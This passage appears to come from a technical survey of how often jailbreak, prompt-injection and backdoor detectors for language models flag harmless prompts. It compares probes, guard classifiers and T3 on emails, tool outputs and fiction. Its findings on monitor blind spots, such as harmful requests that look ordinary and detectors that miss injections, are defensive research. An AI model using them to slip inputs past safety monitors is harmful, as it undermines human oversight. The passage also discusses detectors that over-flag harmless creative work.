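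The retest omits the false positive rate, but a larger benchmark in the same paper includes it. In that benchmark, JailDAM flagged 27.1% of 1,000 harmless prompts and caught 70.6% of the attacks. The harmless prompts came from sources outside the benchmark's training data: 450 image questions from VizWiz, 300 texts from FigTxt, and the 250 harmless questions in XSTest, which use alarming vocabulary.

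Some detectors with other designs did worse on the same prompts. With LLaVA as the protected model, HiddenDetect, which reads hidden states, flagged 16.8% of them, JailGuard flagged 35.3% and GradSafe flagged 64.9%. With Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 37.3%, 51.9% and 44.7%, in the same order. JailGuard's false alarms, at least, had a cause unrelated to any reference set. JailGuard makes altered copies of the input and flags the input if the model's replies to the copies differ too much. One alteration rotates the picture, which can change the right answer to a question about it, so JailGuard flagged many harmless VizWiz questions as attacks.

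### Company emails

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures what happens when a whole source of prompts is missing from the training data. The study uses about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 public collections. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the model will read. Fomin trained probes on the final-layer hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of the user's message. Unlike JailDAM, these probes were trained on both harmful and harmless prompts.

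In a conventional test, every collection contributes prompts to both the training data and the test data. Fomin's alternative, leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, trains a probe on all the collections but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each collection. Fomin merged one very small password collection into a much larger one, which left 17 rounds. AUROC fell from 0.996 in the conventional test to 0.912 when whole collections were left out. It also fell for three other models, from 0.999 to 0.920 for Gemma 3 27B, from 0.998 to 0.845 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, and from 0.998 to 0.829 for its 2-billion-parameter version.

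A pooled AUROC combines missed attacks with false alarms. Five of the collections contain only harmless prompts, though, and on these every error is a false alarm. When Fomin left each one out of training in turn, the probe flagged these shares of it:

| Harmless collection left out | Contents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | everyday instructions | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca | everyday instructions | 2.0% |
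| SoftAge | prompt-engineering examples | 4.9% |
| 10k Prompts Ranked | varied user prompts | 7.6% |
| Enron | company emails | 17.4% |

The probe flagged 0.8% of 4,000 Enron test emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% of 10,000 when it included none. The two samples differ, but that is unlikely to explain a more than twentyfold difference. Reading a different layer or token position did not help much, since the rate stayed between 14.5% and 18.9% in all seven configurations. With a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the rate was 13.5% at one layer and 19.5% at another.

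The training data may explain the high rate on emails. Without Enron, much of the remaining email text came from LLMail, which consists entirely of attacks, and from BIPIA, where 95% of the samples contain one. A probe could then have learned to treat the email format itself as a sign of danger. The same problem may affect fiction. Only about one in ten prompts in WildJailbreak, the study's collection of role-play attacks, is harmless, so a probe trained on it might flag role-play in general, though Fomin did not test for this.

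The low rates for Dolly and OpenOrca may understate how often the probe flags unfamiliar harmless prompts. An audit found that 10.5% of the prompts had an exact copy in another collection, and all the copies were harmless prompts shared between harmless-only collections. Some of the "unseen" instructions were therefore in the training data. The harmless-only collections also resemble one another. In a separate comparison, Fomin left out all five at once, so that the only harmless training prompts came from mixed collections, and the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 5.8% to 9.5%.

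Removing the influence of particular collections was hard. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including giving small collections more weight and penalising features that identify a prompt's source. The best raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. For another remedy, Fomin deleted the 16 directions in the hidden states that best predict which collection a prompt comes from. Accuracy fell by 1.75 points overall, rising by 21.4 points on LLMail but falling by 34.4 points on a collection of attacks on agents. Deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing, so the directions that identify a collection seem to overlap with those that indicate harm.

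### Guardrails on the same prompts

Fomin also ran several ready-made detectors on these prompts. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard are classifiers from Meta. ProtectAI v2 and Deepset v2 are small text classifiers trained on prompt injections. Fomin used Llama 3.1 8B as the "judge" by asking it whether a prompt was malicious. The probe appears twice, at a default threshold of 0.5 and a stricter 0.9.

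| Detector | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Hidden injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
| Llama Guard | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% |
| Llama as judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 4.2% | 0.0% | 73.6% | 8.0% |
| Deepset v2 | 82.4% | 99.8% | 96.6% | over 99.9% |
| Probe, threshold 0.5 | 6.8% | 69.7% | 71.2% | 66.7% |
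| Probe, threshold 0.9 | 3.7% | 64.7% | 59.5% | 53.1% |

Except for Deepset v2, the ready-made detectors flagged fewer harmless prompts than the probe did at its default threshold. This is some evidence that unfamiliar prompts don't always cause many false alarms, but the comparison is uneven because Fomin controlled only the probe's training data. The other detectors' training data may well have included emails and everyday instructions. Some detectors with low false alarm rates also detected attacks poorly. Prompt Guard 2 flagged almost no harmless prompts, but it missed more than half of the attacks in each of the three categories shown.

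The wording of the judge's instructions strongly affected both its false positive rate and its detection rate. Fomin tried four versions on about 10,000 prompts from three injection collections and three harmless ones. The plainest version flagged 1.4% of the harmless prompts and caught 11% of the injections. Adding three worked examples raised these figures to 3.5% and 46%. Telling the model to act as a security analyst raised them to 18.9% and 93%. The analyst version flagged 40.6% of OpenOrca's ordinary instructions and 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA. Fomin used the same model and test prompts each time, so a false positive rate for a judge of this kind applies only to the instructions it was measured with.

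### Harmless output from an agent's tools

AI agents read the output of tools such as calendars, databases and web search, and attackers can plant instructions in that output. Many builders therefore screen every tool output with a small detector. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen of these detectors on tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. Two public benchmarks for agents, AgentDojo and τ-bench, include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model or an attacker and recorded 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks. For comparison, Liu collected about 7,500 passages of ordinary text from web pages, business emails and software README files.

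The table gives the false positive rates of six detectors at their default thresholds. It also gives the share of tasks with at least one flagged output, since a single flag can stop an agent from finishing.

| Detector | Ordinary text | AgentDojo outputs | AgentDojo tasks stopped | τ-bench outputs | τ-bench tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
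| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

ProtectAI v2 is the clearest example of a detector whose false alarm rate on one kind of text does not carry over to others. At the same threshold, it flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless emails, but 30.1% and 66.9% of harmless outputs on the two agent benchmarks. A team that tested it only on web pages and emails would have thought it almost free of false alarms. In Fomin's study, which used a different mix of harmless text, the rate was 4.2%.

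A false alarm does more harm in an agent than in a chat, because a single flagged tool output can stop the whole task. An AgentDojo task in this test has about 3.5 tool outputs on average. If a detector has a 30.1% chance of flagging each output independently, the chance that it flags none in a task is $0.699^{3.5}$, or about 29%. It would therefore stop about 71% of tasks, compared with the 69.1% Liu measured.

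The flagged outputs contained no instructions. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a short record confirming that a password had been updated. It was designed not to flag harmless prompts just because they contain trigger words, but it still raised false alarms on an unfamiliar format. Format accounted for much of the problem. When Liu removed the field names from a set of AgentDojo outputs and kept only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many injections as before. Stripping the markup from README files lowered its false positive rate on them from 24.6% to 5.6%. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for the source of a text. On τ-bench, it flagged 85.6% of harmless outputs when they were labeled "other" and 4.4% when they were labeled as tool results.

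Raising the threshold did not fix the worst detectors. ProtectAI v2 caught 0.5% of the injections when its threshold was set to flag 1% of the harmless outputs in the matched AgentDojo test.

Several detectors had hardly any false alarms on tool outputs and still caught many injections. At a 1% false positive rate, Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench. Its developers had trained it on text that resembles tool output. That kind of training cannot be the whole explanation, because the documentation for Prompt Guard 2 mentions none, and its larger version caught 69.4% of the injections in AgentDojo and 57.9% of those in τ-bench. Qualifire Sentinel reversed the usual pattern, flagging 18.2% of ordinary text and almost no tool outputs.

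Detectors ranked fairly similarly by false alarms on the two agent benchmarks (Kendall's τ was 0.67, where 1 means perfect agreement in rank). Their false alarms on ordinary text did not predict their rank on either benchmark. A rate measured on one kind of harmless text can therefore be informative about a closely related kind, but the agent benchmark rates help little with fiction, because a short story has almost nothing in common with a database record.

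### Real conversations as the reference

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) report in *Watch the Weights* a false positive rate below 1% for a monitor that learned its normal range from chat conversations. The monitor looks for backdoors (hidden trigger phrases that switch off a model's safety training) and for questions on topics that the model's developers trained it to forget.

Zhong and Raghunathan take the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and find the directions in which the weights changed most. For each direction, they record the highest and lowest cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) between that direction and the hidden states of normal conversations. The method flags a new prompt if any of its tokens falls outside the recorded range for any direction.

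The expected false positive rate follows from the same exchangeability argument that supports a conformal threshold. Suppose the monitor has seen $n-1$ harmless samples and receives one more from the same source. For a single direction, the new sample has a chance of $1/n$ of being the highest of all $n$ and the same chance of being the lowest. With $t$ directions the chance of a flag is therefore at most about

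$$\frac{2t}{n}.$$

The main experiments use 40 directions per layer, or 1,280 in a model with 32 layers. With that many directions, the bound drops below 1% only after about 256,000 samples. This bound is a worst case, and the actual rate can be much lower because one odd prompt may fall outside the range in many directions at once.

For normal traffic, Zhong and Raghunathan used WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and UltraChat, a collection of machine-written dialogues. Across nine backdoor set-ups, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of the replies to prompts with a trigger. WildChat is a broader reference than a set of recipes and emails because it contains whatever its users asked for, including fiction. But the harmless traffic in the test resembled the calibration data, so the test did not measure how often the monitor would flag a kind of request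 missing from both collections. It is also easier to distinguish a trigger phrase from a fictional murder scene than to distinguish a disguised harmful request from one.

A smaller experiment in the paper is more relevant to harmful requests, and it used no reference set. Zhong and Raghunathan gave a model two instructions, one to say something cheerful and one to say curse words, and took the difference between the hidden states as a direction. They then compared 313 harmful prompts with 313 harmless ones that GPT-4.1 had written to match their grammar. The direction separated the two groups well, though it could not reliably identify prompts with a backdoor trigger. A detector that reads hidden states can therefore sometimes separate harmful prompts from harmless ones with similar wording. However, the paper gives no false positive rate for this comparison, and the harmless prompts may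 be about much tamer subjects than a crime novel.

### What these tests imply for fiction

Very few studies directly measure false positives on creative requests. The JailDAM retest and the studies by Fomin and Liu give no separate false positive rate for fiction, role-play or poetry, but some of their harmless prompts allow rough upper limits on these rates.

Dolly is one such case. Its public labels mark 709 of its 15,011 instructions (4.7%) as creative writing. Fomin's probe flagged about 40 of 10,000 Dolly prompts when none of its training data came from Dolly. If the 10,000 were a random sample, about 470 of them were creative requests, and the probe flagged at most 9% of these even if they account for all 40 false alarms. The true figure is probably much lower. But Dolly is a general collection of instructions, and few of its creative requests are likely to be as dark as the novelist's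 request about a strangling. The overlap between the harmless collections may also have reduced false alarms here.

Of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, 25 ask for private details about fictional characters, and some others ask about violence in video games. None of these fiction-related prompts requires a detector to judge a long scene, a narrator or an assigned persona. JailDAM's 27.1% false positive rate covers XSTest and two other sources combined, so it does not show how many of these prompts the detector flagged.

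A recent detector called HERALD did well on XSTest. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, argue that harmful intent becomes clearer to a language model from layer to layer, and that a detector should follow this development instead of reading one layer. At each layer $l$ they compute the direction that best separates harmful from harmless training prompts,

$$v_l\propto S_l^{-1}\left(\mu_l^{\text{harm}}-\mu_l^{\text{safe}}\right),$$

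where the two $\mu$ terms are the average hidden states of each group and $S_l$ measures the variation within the groups. HERALD then measures how closely a new prompt's hidden state aligns with $v_l$ at every layer. For harmful prompts the alignment tends to rise steadily with depth, and for harmless ones it stays flat or wobbles. A small network classifies the prompt from seven features of this curve, such as its final height, how steadily it rises and the layer at which it takes off.

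Mohammad and Bayazıt report macro-averaged F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and then averages the two classes. On XSTest, which has 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, HERALD scored between 90.8 and 95.8, depending on the protected model. F1 combines false alarms and missed attacks, so these scores give only an upper limit on the false alarm rate. HERALD would reach that limit if it caught every harmful prompt and all its errors were false alarms. It would then have flagged about 19 harmless prompts, or 8%, at a score of 95.8, and about 17% at a score of 90.8. Even the higher limit is far below the 40% to 80% that Wang and colleagues measured for their probes on the same prompts, which shows that a detector built on hidden states need not react to every alarming word.

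The same calculation gives an upper limit on false alarms for prompts closer to role-play. According to Fomin, the WildJailbreak test set has 2,210 prompts, of which about 210 are harmless. Many of the harmless ones look like jailbreaks, with features such as an invented persona or an elaborate fictional frame. HERALD scored 98.4 on WildJailbreak with its best model and 92.1 with its worst. If Mohammad and Bayazıt used the same 2,210 prompts, the best version flagged at most about 12 of the 210 harmless ones (6%), and the worst at most about 53 (25%).

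This is the most encouraging figure for creative users in any of these studies, but HERALD had an advantage over one-class detectors because it was trained on labelled examples of both harmful and harmless prompts, from WildGuardMix. The Allen Institute for AI produced both WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, partly with the same tool for generating jailbreak-style prompts. The training data included harmless prompts in that style, so the role-play in the test was not truly unfamiliar. On ToxicChat, which consists of real users' messages to a chatbot, HERALD scored only 62.7 to 74.6.

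Fomin's study hints at a less favourable result. Its Qualifire collection has 5,000 prompts, 60% of them harmless, and includes many examples of role-play. The probe misclassified 4.2% of Qualifire's test prompts after training on other prompts from the collection, but 22.2% of the whole collection when trained on none of it. Fomin does not break these errors down into missed attacks and false alarms, so the share that fell on harmless role-play is unknown.

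## Reference sets drawn from many domains

If a detector flags stories because its reference set contains none, the obvious remedy is to add some. A builder can collect harmless prompts from several domains, such as everyday instructions, fiction, code, medicine and other languages, so that the detector treats legitimate variety as normal. Fomin's results are somewhat encouraging, since the probe rarely flagged company emails once its training data included some. But that probe had also learned from attacks. A one-class detector learns only from harmless examples, and each added domain lets more prompts pass, including harmful ones.

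### One distribution or several

The builder can pool all the prompts and fit one mean and one covariance matrix, or fit each domain separately and score a new prompt by its distance to the nearest one. With $K$ domains, the second score is

$$s(z)=\min_{k=1,\dots,K}\sqrt{(z-\mu_k)^\top\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(z-\mu_k)},$$

so a prompt passes if it is typical of any single domain.

A one-dimensional example shows the difference between pooling domains and keeping them separate. Suppose everyday instructions have a mean of 0 and programming questions a mean of 8, with equal numbers of prompts and a standard deviation of 1 in each domain. The pooled mean is 4 and the pooled variance is $1+4^2=17$, which gives a standard deviation of 4.12. A harmful prompt at 4 is at the pooled mean, so it gets the best possible score, although there are almost no harmless prompts near it. With separate domains, the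 same prompt is 4 standard deviations from the nearest mean, so a cut-off of 2.58, which flags 1% of the harmless prompts, also flags this one.

The builder then adds crime fiction, centred at 4.5 with the same standard deviation. The harmful prompt is now half a standard deviation from the centre of a harmless domain, so the detector doesn't flag it. The table extends the example to a group of harmful prompts spread around 4 with a standard deviation of 1. The pooled detector has its own 1% cut-off, and both detectors with separate domains use a cut-off of 2.58.

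| Detector | Crime fiction flagged | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Two domains, pooled | almost none | almost none |
| Two domains, separate | 79% | 84% |
| Three domains, separate | almost none | almost none |

The last detector is no better than the first. Its three accepted ranges run from −2.58 to 2.58, from 1.92 to 7.08 and from 5.42 to 10.58, so they overlap and leave no gap in which it could flag anything. Covering more domains lets the novelist's request through, but it also lets through harmful requests that resemble it.

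A one-dimensional picture makes the trade-off between false positives and missed harmful requests look worse than it has to be. In an embedding with a thousand coordinates, a harmful request can be close to crime fiction in subject but far from it in some other respect. The builder has to measure whether a given encoder captures that difference.

A Gaussian mixture is a softer version of the per-domain score. It adds up a bell curve for each cluster, weighted by the cluster's share of the reference set, and treats a low total as suspicious. Because of the weights, it can flag many harmless prompts from a small domain. Suppose 99% of the reference prompts are everyday instructions and 1% are fiction, in two well-separated clusters with the same spread. In one dimension, a prompt at the centre of the fiction cluster has the same density as an everyday instruction about 3 standard deviations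 from the everyday mean. A cut-off that flags the least dense 1% of harmless prompts will flag roughly three quarters of the fiction. The distance to the nearest domain ignores the weights, and a cut-off of 2.58 standard deviations would flag about 1% of the fiction. Adding a few hundred stories to 40,000 instructions and fitting a mixture may therefore do little to reduce false positives on fiction.

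### How T3 measures typicality

T3, which Ganguly and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, draws its reference set from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant and uses a more elaborate score than a distance. These sources are not very diverse, because all three consist of general-purpose instructions and conversations. The paper's appendix also lists a fourth source with an equal share, Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a collection of chat replies that people ranked in pairs, but the main text doesn't mention it as part of the reference set.

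Three encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) each turn a prompt into a vector, which T3 scales to length one. T3 then draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. It also draws a ball around every test prompt, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other test prompts. For each test prompt it computes four measures from these balls, which the conference poster by Ganguly and colleagues explains roughly as follows:

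| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Precision | whether the test prompt lies inside any reference ball (1 or 0) |
| Density | the number of reference balls that contain the test prompt, divided by $k$ times the number of reference prompts |
| Recall | the share of reference prompts inside the test prompt's ball |
| Coverage | whether the test prompt's ball contains any reference prompt (1 or 0) |

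Precision and recall here differ from the precision and recall that measure a detector's errors. The four measures also overlap, since precision is 1 exactly when density is above zero, and coverage is 1 exactly when recall is above zero.

With three encoders, each prompt yields a profile of twelve numbers. T3 fits a density model to the profiles of harmless prompts. One version uses a Gaussian mixture, and the other uses a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of the harmless points. A prompt with an unusual profile gets a high score.

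Ganguly and colleagues prove what the measures should average when test and reference prompts come from the same distribution. Recall, for example, averages $k/n$ for $n$ test prompts, because a reference prompt is then equally likely to take any rank among the $n$ distances from the test prompt. They also prove that coverage falls when the distributions differ. A calculation with $k=5$ and equally large test and reference sets shows why. A test prompt's ball contains no reference prompt only if its five nearest neighbours are all test prompts. Where both kinds of prompt are equally dense, the chance of that is $(1/2)^5$, about 3%, so coverage averages 97%. Where test prompts are ten times as dense as reference prompts, the chance is $(10/11)^5$, about 62%, and coverage drops to 38%.

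This calculation doesn't depend on whether the test prompts are harmful. A batch of short stories would lower the coverage just as a batch of attacks would. The proofs are about detecting a difference between two distributions, and a conformal p-value can't do more than that.

Recall and coverage also have a practical drawback, because they need a batch of test prompts and a chat service may have to judge one prompt by itself. Yet the detector's low false positive rates depend mostly on these two metrics. When Ganguly and colleagues kept only precision and density, the reported FPR@95 on four benchmarks rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%.

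The make-up of the batch probably matters as much as having one. In a benchmark, hundreds or thousands of similar harmful prompts arrive together, so their balls are small and contain few reference prompts. In real traffic, harmful prompts are rare. A harmful prompt's nearest neighbours in the batch will mostly be harmless, and its ball may reach well into the reference set, which makes the prompt look more typical. Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into vLLM, a program for running language models, where it scores texts in batches of 32. They found that it added between 1.5% and 6% to the running time, but they did not measure its accuracy in that setting.

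### What the reported error rates mean

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 as a measure of false alarms, but their numbers do not fit that definition. The OR-Bench test has 1,500 harmless prompts and 600 toxic ones. T3's 22.17% equals 133 of the 600 toxic prompts, and no whole number of the harmless prompts gives that percentage. The 15.77% on AdvBench likewise equals 82 of its 520 harmful prompts.

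The F1 scores on OR-Bench also suggest that the harmless prompts were the positive class, as in Sun and colleagues' work on images. Five of the weakest detectors have a best F1 of 0.8333, which is the score a detector gets by calling everything positive when the positive class is the 1,500 harmless prompts out of 2,100. FPR@95 is therefore apparently the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when 95% of harmless prompts pass.

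On this reading, the false positive rate is fixed at 5% in every test, and T3's 22.2% on OR-Bench, Llama Guard 3-1B's 14.8% and DuoGuard's 43.5% are all shares of toxic prompts missed. The paper's claims of far fewer false positives and 75% fewer over-refusals would then be about missed attacks. Missing fewer attacks is useful, but these results don't measure how often T3 flags harmless prompts.

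The table gives the main results for both versions of T3.

| Harmful prompts from | AUROC, mixture | AUROC, SVM | Reported FPR@95, mixture | Reported FPR@95, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.989 | 0.994 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.987 | 0.991 | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 0.925 | 0.968 | 20.8% | 17.2% |
| AdvBench | 0.968 | 0.958 | 15.8% | 17.3% |
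| HarmBench | 0.758 | 0.810 | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.759 | 0.862 | 53.6% | 45.4% |
| XSTest | 0.679 | 0.580 | 81.4% | 87.6% |
| OR-Bench | 0.911 | 0.934 | 22.2% | 25.2% |

T3 does best on abusive posts, which look nothing like requests to an assistant. Its 2.0% on OffensEval is about a 26-fold reduction from the best baseline, the 51.7% of Google's toxicity-scoring service, the Perspective API. Ganguly and colleagues report a 37-fold reduction because they treat DuoGuard, at 75.2%, as the best baseline, although their own results show lower rates for both Perspective and the guard model PolyGuard (53.2%). On CivilComments, Perspective did slightly better than T3 (AUROC 0.971, FPR@95 14.1%).

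The detector is much weaker when harmful prompts resemble ordinary requests. On XSTest, its AUROC was 0.68 with the mixture and 0.58 with the SVM, compared with 0.84 for DuoGuard. XSTest's harmful questions are short, plainly worded and similar in form to the instructions in Alpaca, so a detector that flags unusual prompts would be expected to do poorly on them.

Simpler scores did even worse on the same embeddings. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.27 on AdvBench and 0.23 on XSTest. Values this far below 0.5 mean that harmful prompts usually looked more typical than harmless ones, like the harmful prompt at 4 in the pooled example. Distance to the nearest neighbours did better but stayed below 0.5 on both datasets (0.42 and 0.45).

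The mixed reference set may have contributed to Mahalanobis distance's low scores. The method separated safe from toxic text with an AUROC of 0.944 when the safe texts came from Alpaca alone, but reached only 0.62 to 0.73 on six toxicity benchmarks with the mixed reference set. This drop is consistent with broader coverage making toxic text harder to detect, though the two experiments also used different toxic texts.

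Using separate clusters did not solve the problem here. Ganguly and colleagues ran a plain Gaussian mixture with eight clusters on the embeddings, and its AUROC differed from that of a single Gaussian by less than 0.004 on all twelve benchmarks where they tried both. This is weak evidence against per-domain scoring, because the clusters shared one covariance matrix and did not correspond to known domains, and three or four collections of everyday chat may not contain much to separate. But it does suggest that splitting a reference set does not help by itself.

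Ganguly and colleagues also tried to improve T3 by having a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, write a safety analysis of each prompt and place it in front of the text before encoding. On OR-Bench, this lowered the mixture version's AUROC from 0.911 to 0.859. They attribute the drop to the explicit safety labels moving borderline but safe prompts towards the harmful ones.

### When the reference set contains harmful text

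A wide reference set is harder to keep clean, and T3 did worst when its reference set was not clean. The data came from hh-rlhf, in which people compared two replies and chose the better one. Ganguly and colleagues used the chosen replies as the safe reference and the rejected replies as the harmful test set. Every method, including T3, had an AUROC of about 0.5. The chosen replies contained a lot of toxic text, such as lists of profanities, and their cosine similarity to the rejected replies exceeded 0.95.

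They conclude that T3 depends on careful curation of the reference set. That is surely right, but the experiment doesn't show that poor curation caused the failure. The two sides sometimes differed by a single word, so the detector would probably have failed even with cleaner text. The appendix also lists hh-rlhf as a quarter of the reference set for the toxicity tests, which is odd because T3 did well on them. Either some toxic text in the reference set does limited damage, or the prompts taken from hh-rlhf were much cleaner than the replies.

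### Does T3 transfer to new domains?

Ganguly and colleagues claim that a single model trained on general English prompts transfers almost perfectly to specialised domains. The mixture version has an AUROC of 0.996 for code, and the SVM version has 0.998 for human resources. The harmful prompts in these tests are policy violations from PolyGuard, a data set organised by domain (not the guard model of the same name). The harmless prompts come from a held-out part of the same general corpus as the reference set.

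The code test compares harmful code requests with harmless everyday instructions, so a detector that flagged every code request would score just as well. The score of 0.996 shows that harmful code requests look unusual next to recipes and emails. Programmers also want to know whether harmless code requests look unusual, but the test doesn't include a set of them.

None of the three seemingly relevant experiments in the appendix fills this gap. The OR-Bench run comes closest, because its harmless prompts look risky. But Ganguly and colleagues replaced the general reference set with 3,500 of OR-Bench's own harmless prompts and tested on 1,500 more from the same pool. The result is decent evidence for the remedy, though not for transfer: once the reference set contains alarming but harmless prompts, T3 can separate others like them from toxic ones fairly well. The paper doesn't report a run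 on the same prompts with the general reference set, which would have shown how much the added coverage helped.

Another experiment uses 46 jailbreaks made with HILL, a method that rewrites harmful requests as a student's questions ("I am studying chemistry..."). With 1,250 prompts from Dolly as the reference set, T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 and missed 2 of the 46. The harmless test prompts again came from Dolly, so the experiment does not show whether T3 would let through a real chemistry student, who may use the same phrases.

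The WildGuardMix test disadvantages creative users more directly. Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if it was labelled "harmful" or written in an adversarial style, so T3 is supposed to flag even a harmless request framed as elaborate role-play. Some of the false alarms that a wider reference set is meant to prevent therefore raise T3's AUROC, which was 0.86 to 0.89 on the human-labelled part.

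The evidence on languages is a little better. The harmful prompts came in up to 14 languages, and the paper describes the reference set as English, so a detector that flagged everything not in English would again have scored well. But if a foreign language alone made a prompt look unusual, harmful prompts in Japanese should have been easier to detect than those in English, and the SVM version's AUROC on RTP-LX, a multilingual toxicity benchmark, was almost the same for both (0.982 for Japanese and 0.980 for English). Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a difference, but they suggest that multilingual encoders place a text near its translation. If so, the detector might not flag a harmless recipe in Japanese, even with no Japanese in the reference set.

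Ganguly and colleagues also mention a case where transfer plainly fails, though they present it as a success. With mathematics problems as the reference set, T3 and most of the simpler methods distinguish philosophy, literature and cooking from mathematics almost perfectly. This is useful for a tutoring service that should answer only mathematics questions, but a safety detector built this way would flag harmless requests, such as one for a poem.

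A proper test would run harmless prompts from each domain through the finished detector and report a false positive rate for each domain. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) does something close to this for a monitor that scores both the user's intent and the safety of the model's reply. Its five harmless collections are mathematics problems from MATH and GSM8K, Python exercises from MBPP, science questions from OpenBookQA, and Dolly. The average false positive rate for replies was 0.04% with one protected model and 0.01% with another. However, a reply to a mathematics exercise contains very little that could trigger a safety monitor. The collections also lack fiction, apart from the creative requests in Dolly.

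### When a few keywords decide the score

A more basic objection is that coverage may not be the main problem. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studies probes designed to detect help with biological, chemical and other mass-casualty weapons. It starts from SWiM, a probe that Cunningham and colleagues had already trained with a lot of harmless text from these fields but that still flagged harmless biology questions. The paper attributes these false positives to the way SWiM combines its scores for single tokens, which lets a few alarming words outweigh everything else.

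SWiM gives every token a score and averages the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens. Call the average for the window that ends at token $t$ $\bar z_t$. During training, SWiM weights the windows by

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}}}.$$

Suppose a harmless conversation has 100 windows, and one word ("anthrax", say) scores 48 while every other token scores 0. The 16 windows that contain the word each have an average score of 3, and together they receive about 79% of the weight.

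He and colleagues replace this weighting with the plain average of the $K$ highest windows, where $K=8$ worked best. They add a penalty on the variance of the window scores,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SegVar}}=\frac{\sum_t p_t\,(\bar z_t-\mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t},$$

in which $p_t$ gives more weight to suspicious windows and $\mu$ is the weighted mean. The penalty discourages isolated spikes. They apply it only to harmless training conversations, because a harmful conversation may really have its evidence in a few scattered places. Applying it to harmful conversations as well made detection slightly worse.

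They measure the result with log-space AUROC, which covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and spreads its attention evenly on a logarithmic scale. For a service with many harmless users, this is more informative than ordinary AUROC. On the biology tests, the scores for three protected models were:

| How the probe combines scores | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
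| SWiM | 65.35% | 60.87% | 70.53% |
| Average of the top eight windows | 78.83% | 77.72% | 82.87% |
| The same, with the variance penalty | 82.15% | 80.47% | 84.62% |

Ordinary AUROC on Llama rose only from 97.40% to 98.21%, so most of the problem had not been visible in the original, near-perfect score. He and colleagues also report that the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate rose by 35.55%. The gains in chemistry were smaller. Log-space AUROC on Llama rose from 78.93% to 81.68%, an increase about as large as the variation between training runs.

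The large improvement measured in biology stands, but its cause is less clear. Averaging the eight highest windows does not by itself ensure that the evidence comes from different parts of a conversation, contrary to what He and colleagues suggest, because neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. In the example with one alarming word, all eight windows contain that word, and their average is still 3. The variance penalty does target a lone spike, but it accounts for the smaller part of the gain.

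He and colleagues also built a test to isolate this kind of error. They combined 64 biological keywords with 12 innocent settings, such as crossword clues, typo corrections and questions about word origins, and had a language model write a prompt for each pair. A second model rated the prompts for suspiciousness, and they kept the 448 that it rated clearly innocent. All the probes and a fine-tuned guard model did worse on this test than on the main biology tests. The new method helped only a little. It beat SWiM by 1.53 percentage points of AUROC on Llama and 2.66 on Qwen3, and on each model another method did better.

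Two of their examples come from a science-fiction novelist who wants names for invented diseases and suggests "Neo-Ebola" and "brucillex syndrome". SWiM flagged both requests, and the new method passed both. Most of the probes wrongly flagged players who asked for advice on a game like *Plague Inc.*, in which the player spreads a disease. These examples were selected and don't show error rates. The researchers also warn that long expert conversations full of technical terms still cause false alarms, because the suspicious evidence in them is sustained. The evidence in a chapter about a poisoning is also sustained, so a rule that discounts isolated spikes may do little to prevent false alarms there.

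Wider data may still help. He and colleagues changed how the probe combines scores but did not vary the amount of harmless data, so they cannot tell how much adding more would have helped. When Kale and Vishwanath changed the data, their probes' false alarms fell sharply in familiar applications. The objection also applies less to T3, which encodes a prompt as a whole and never takes the maximum over tokens, than to Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, which raises an alarm if any single token falls outside the normal range.

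### Choosing the domains

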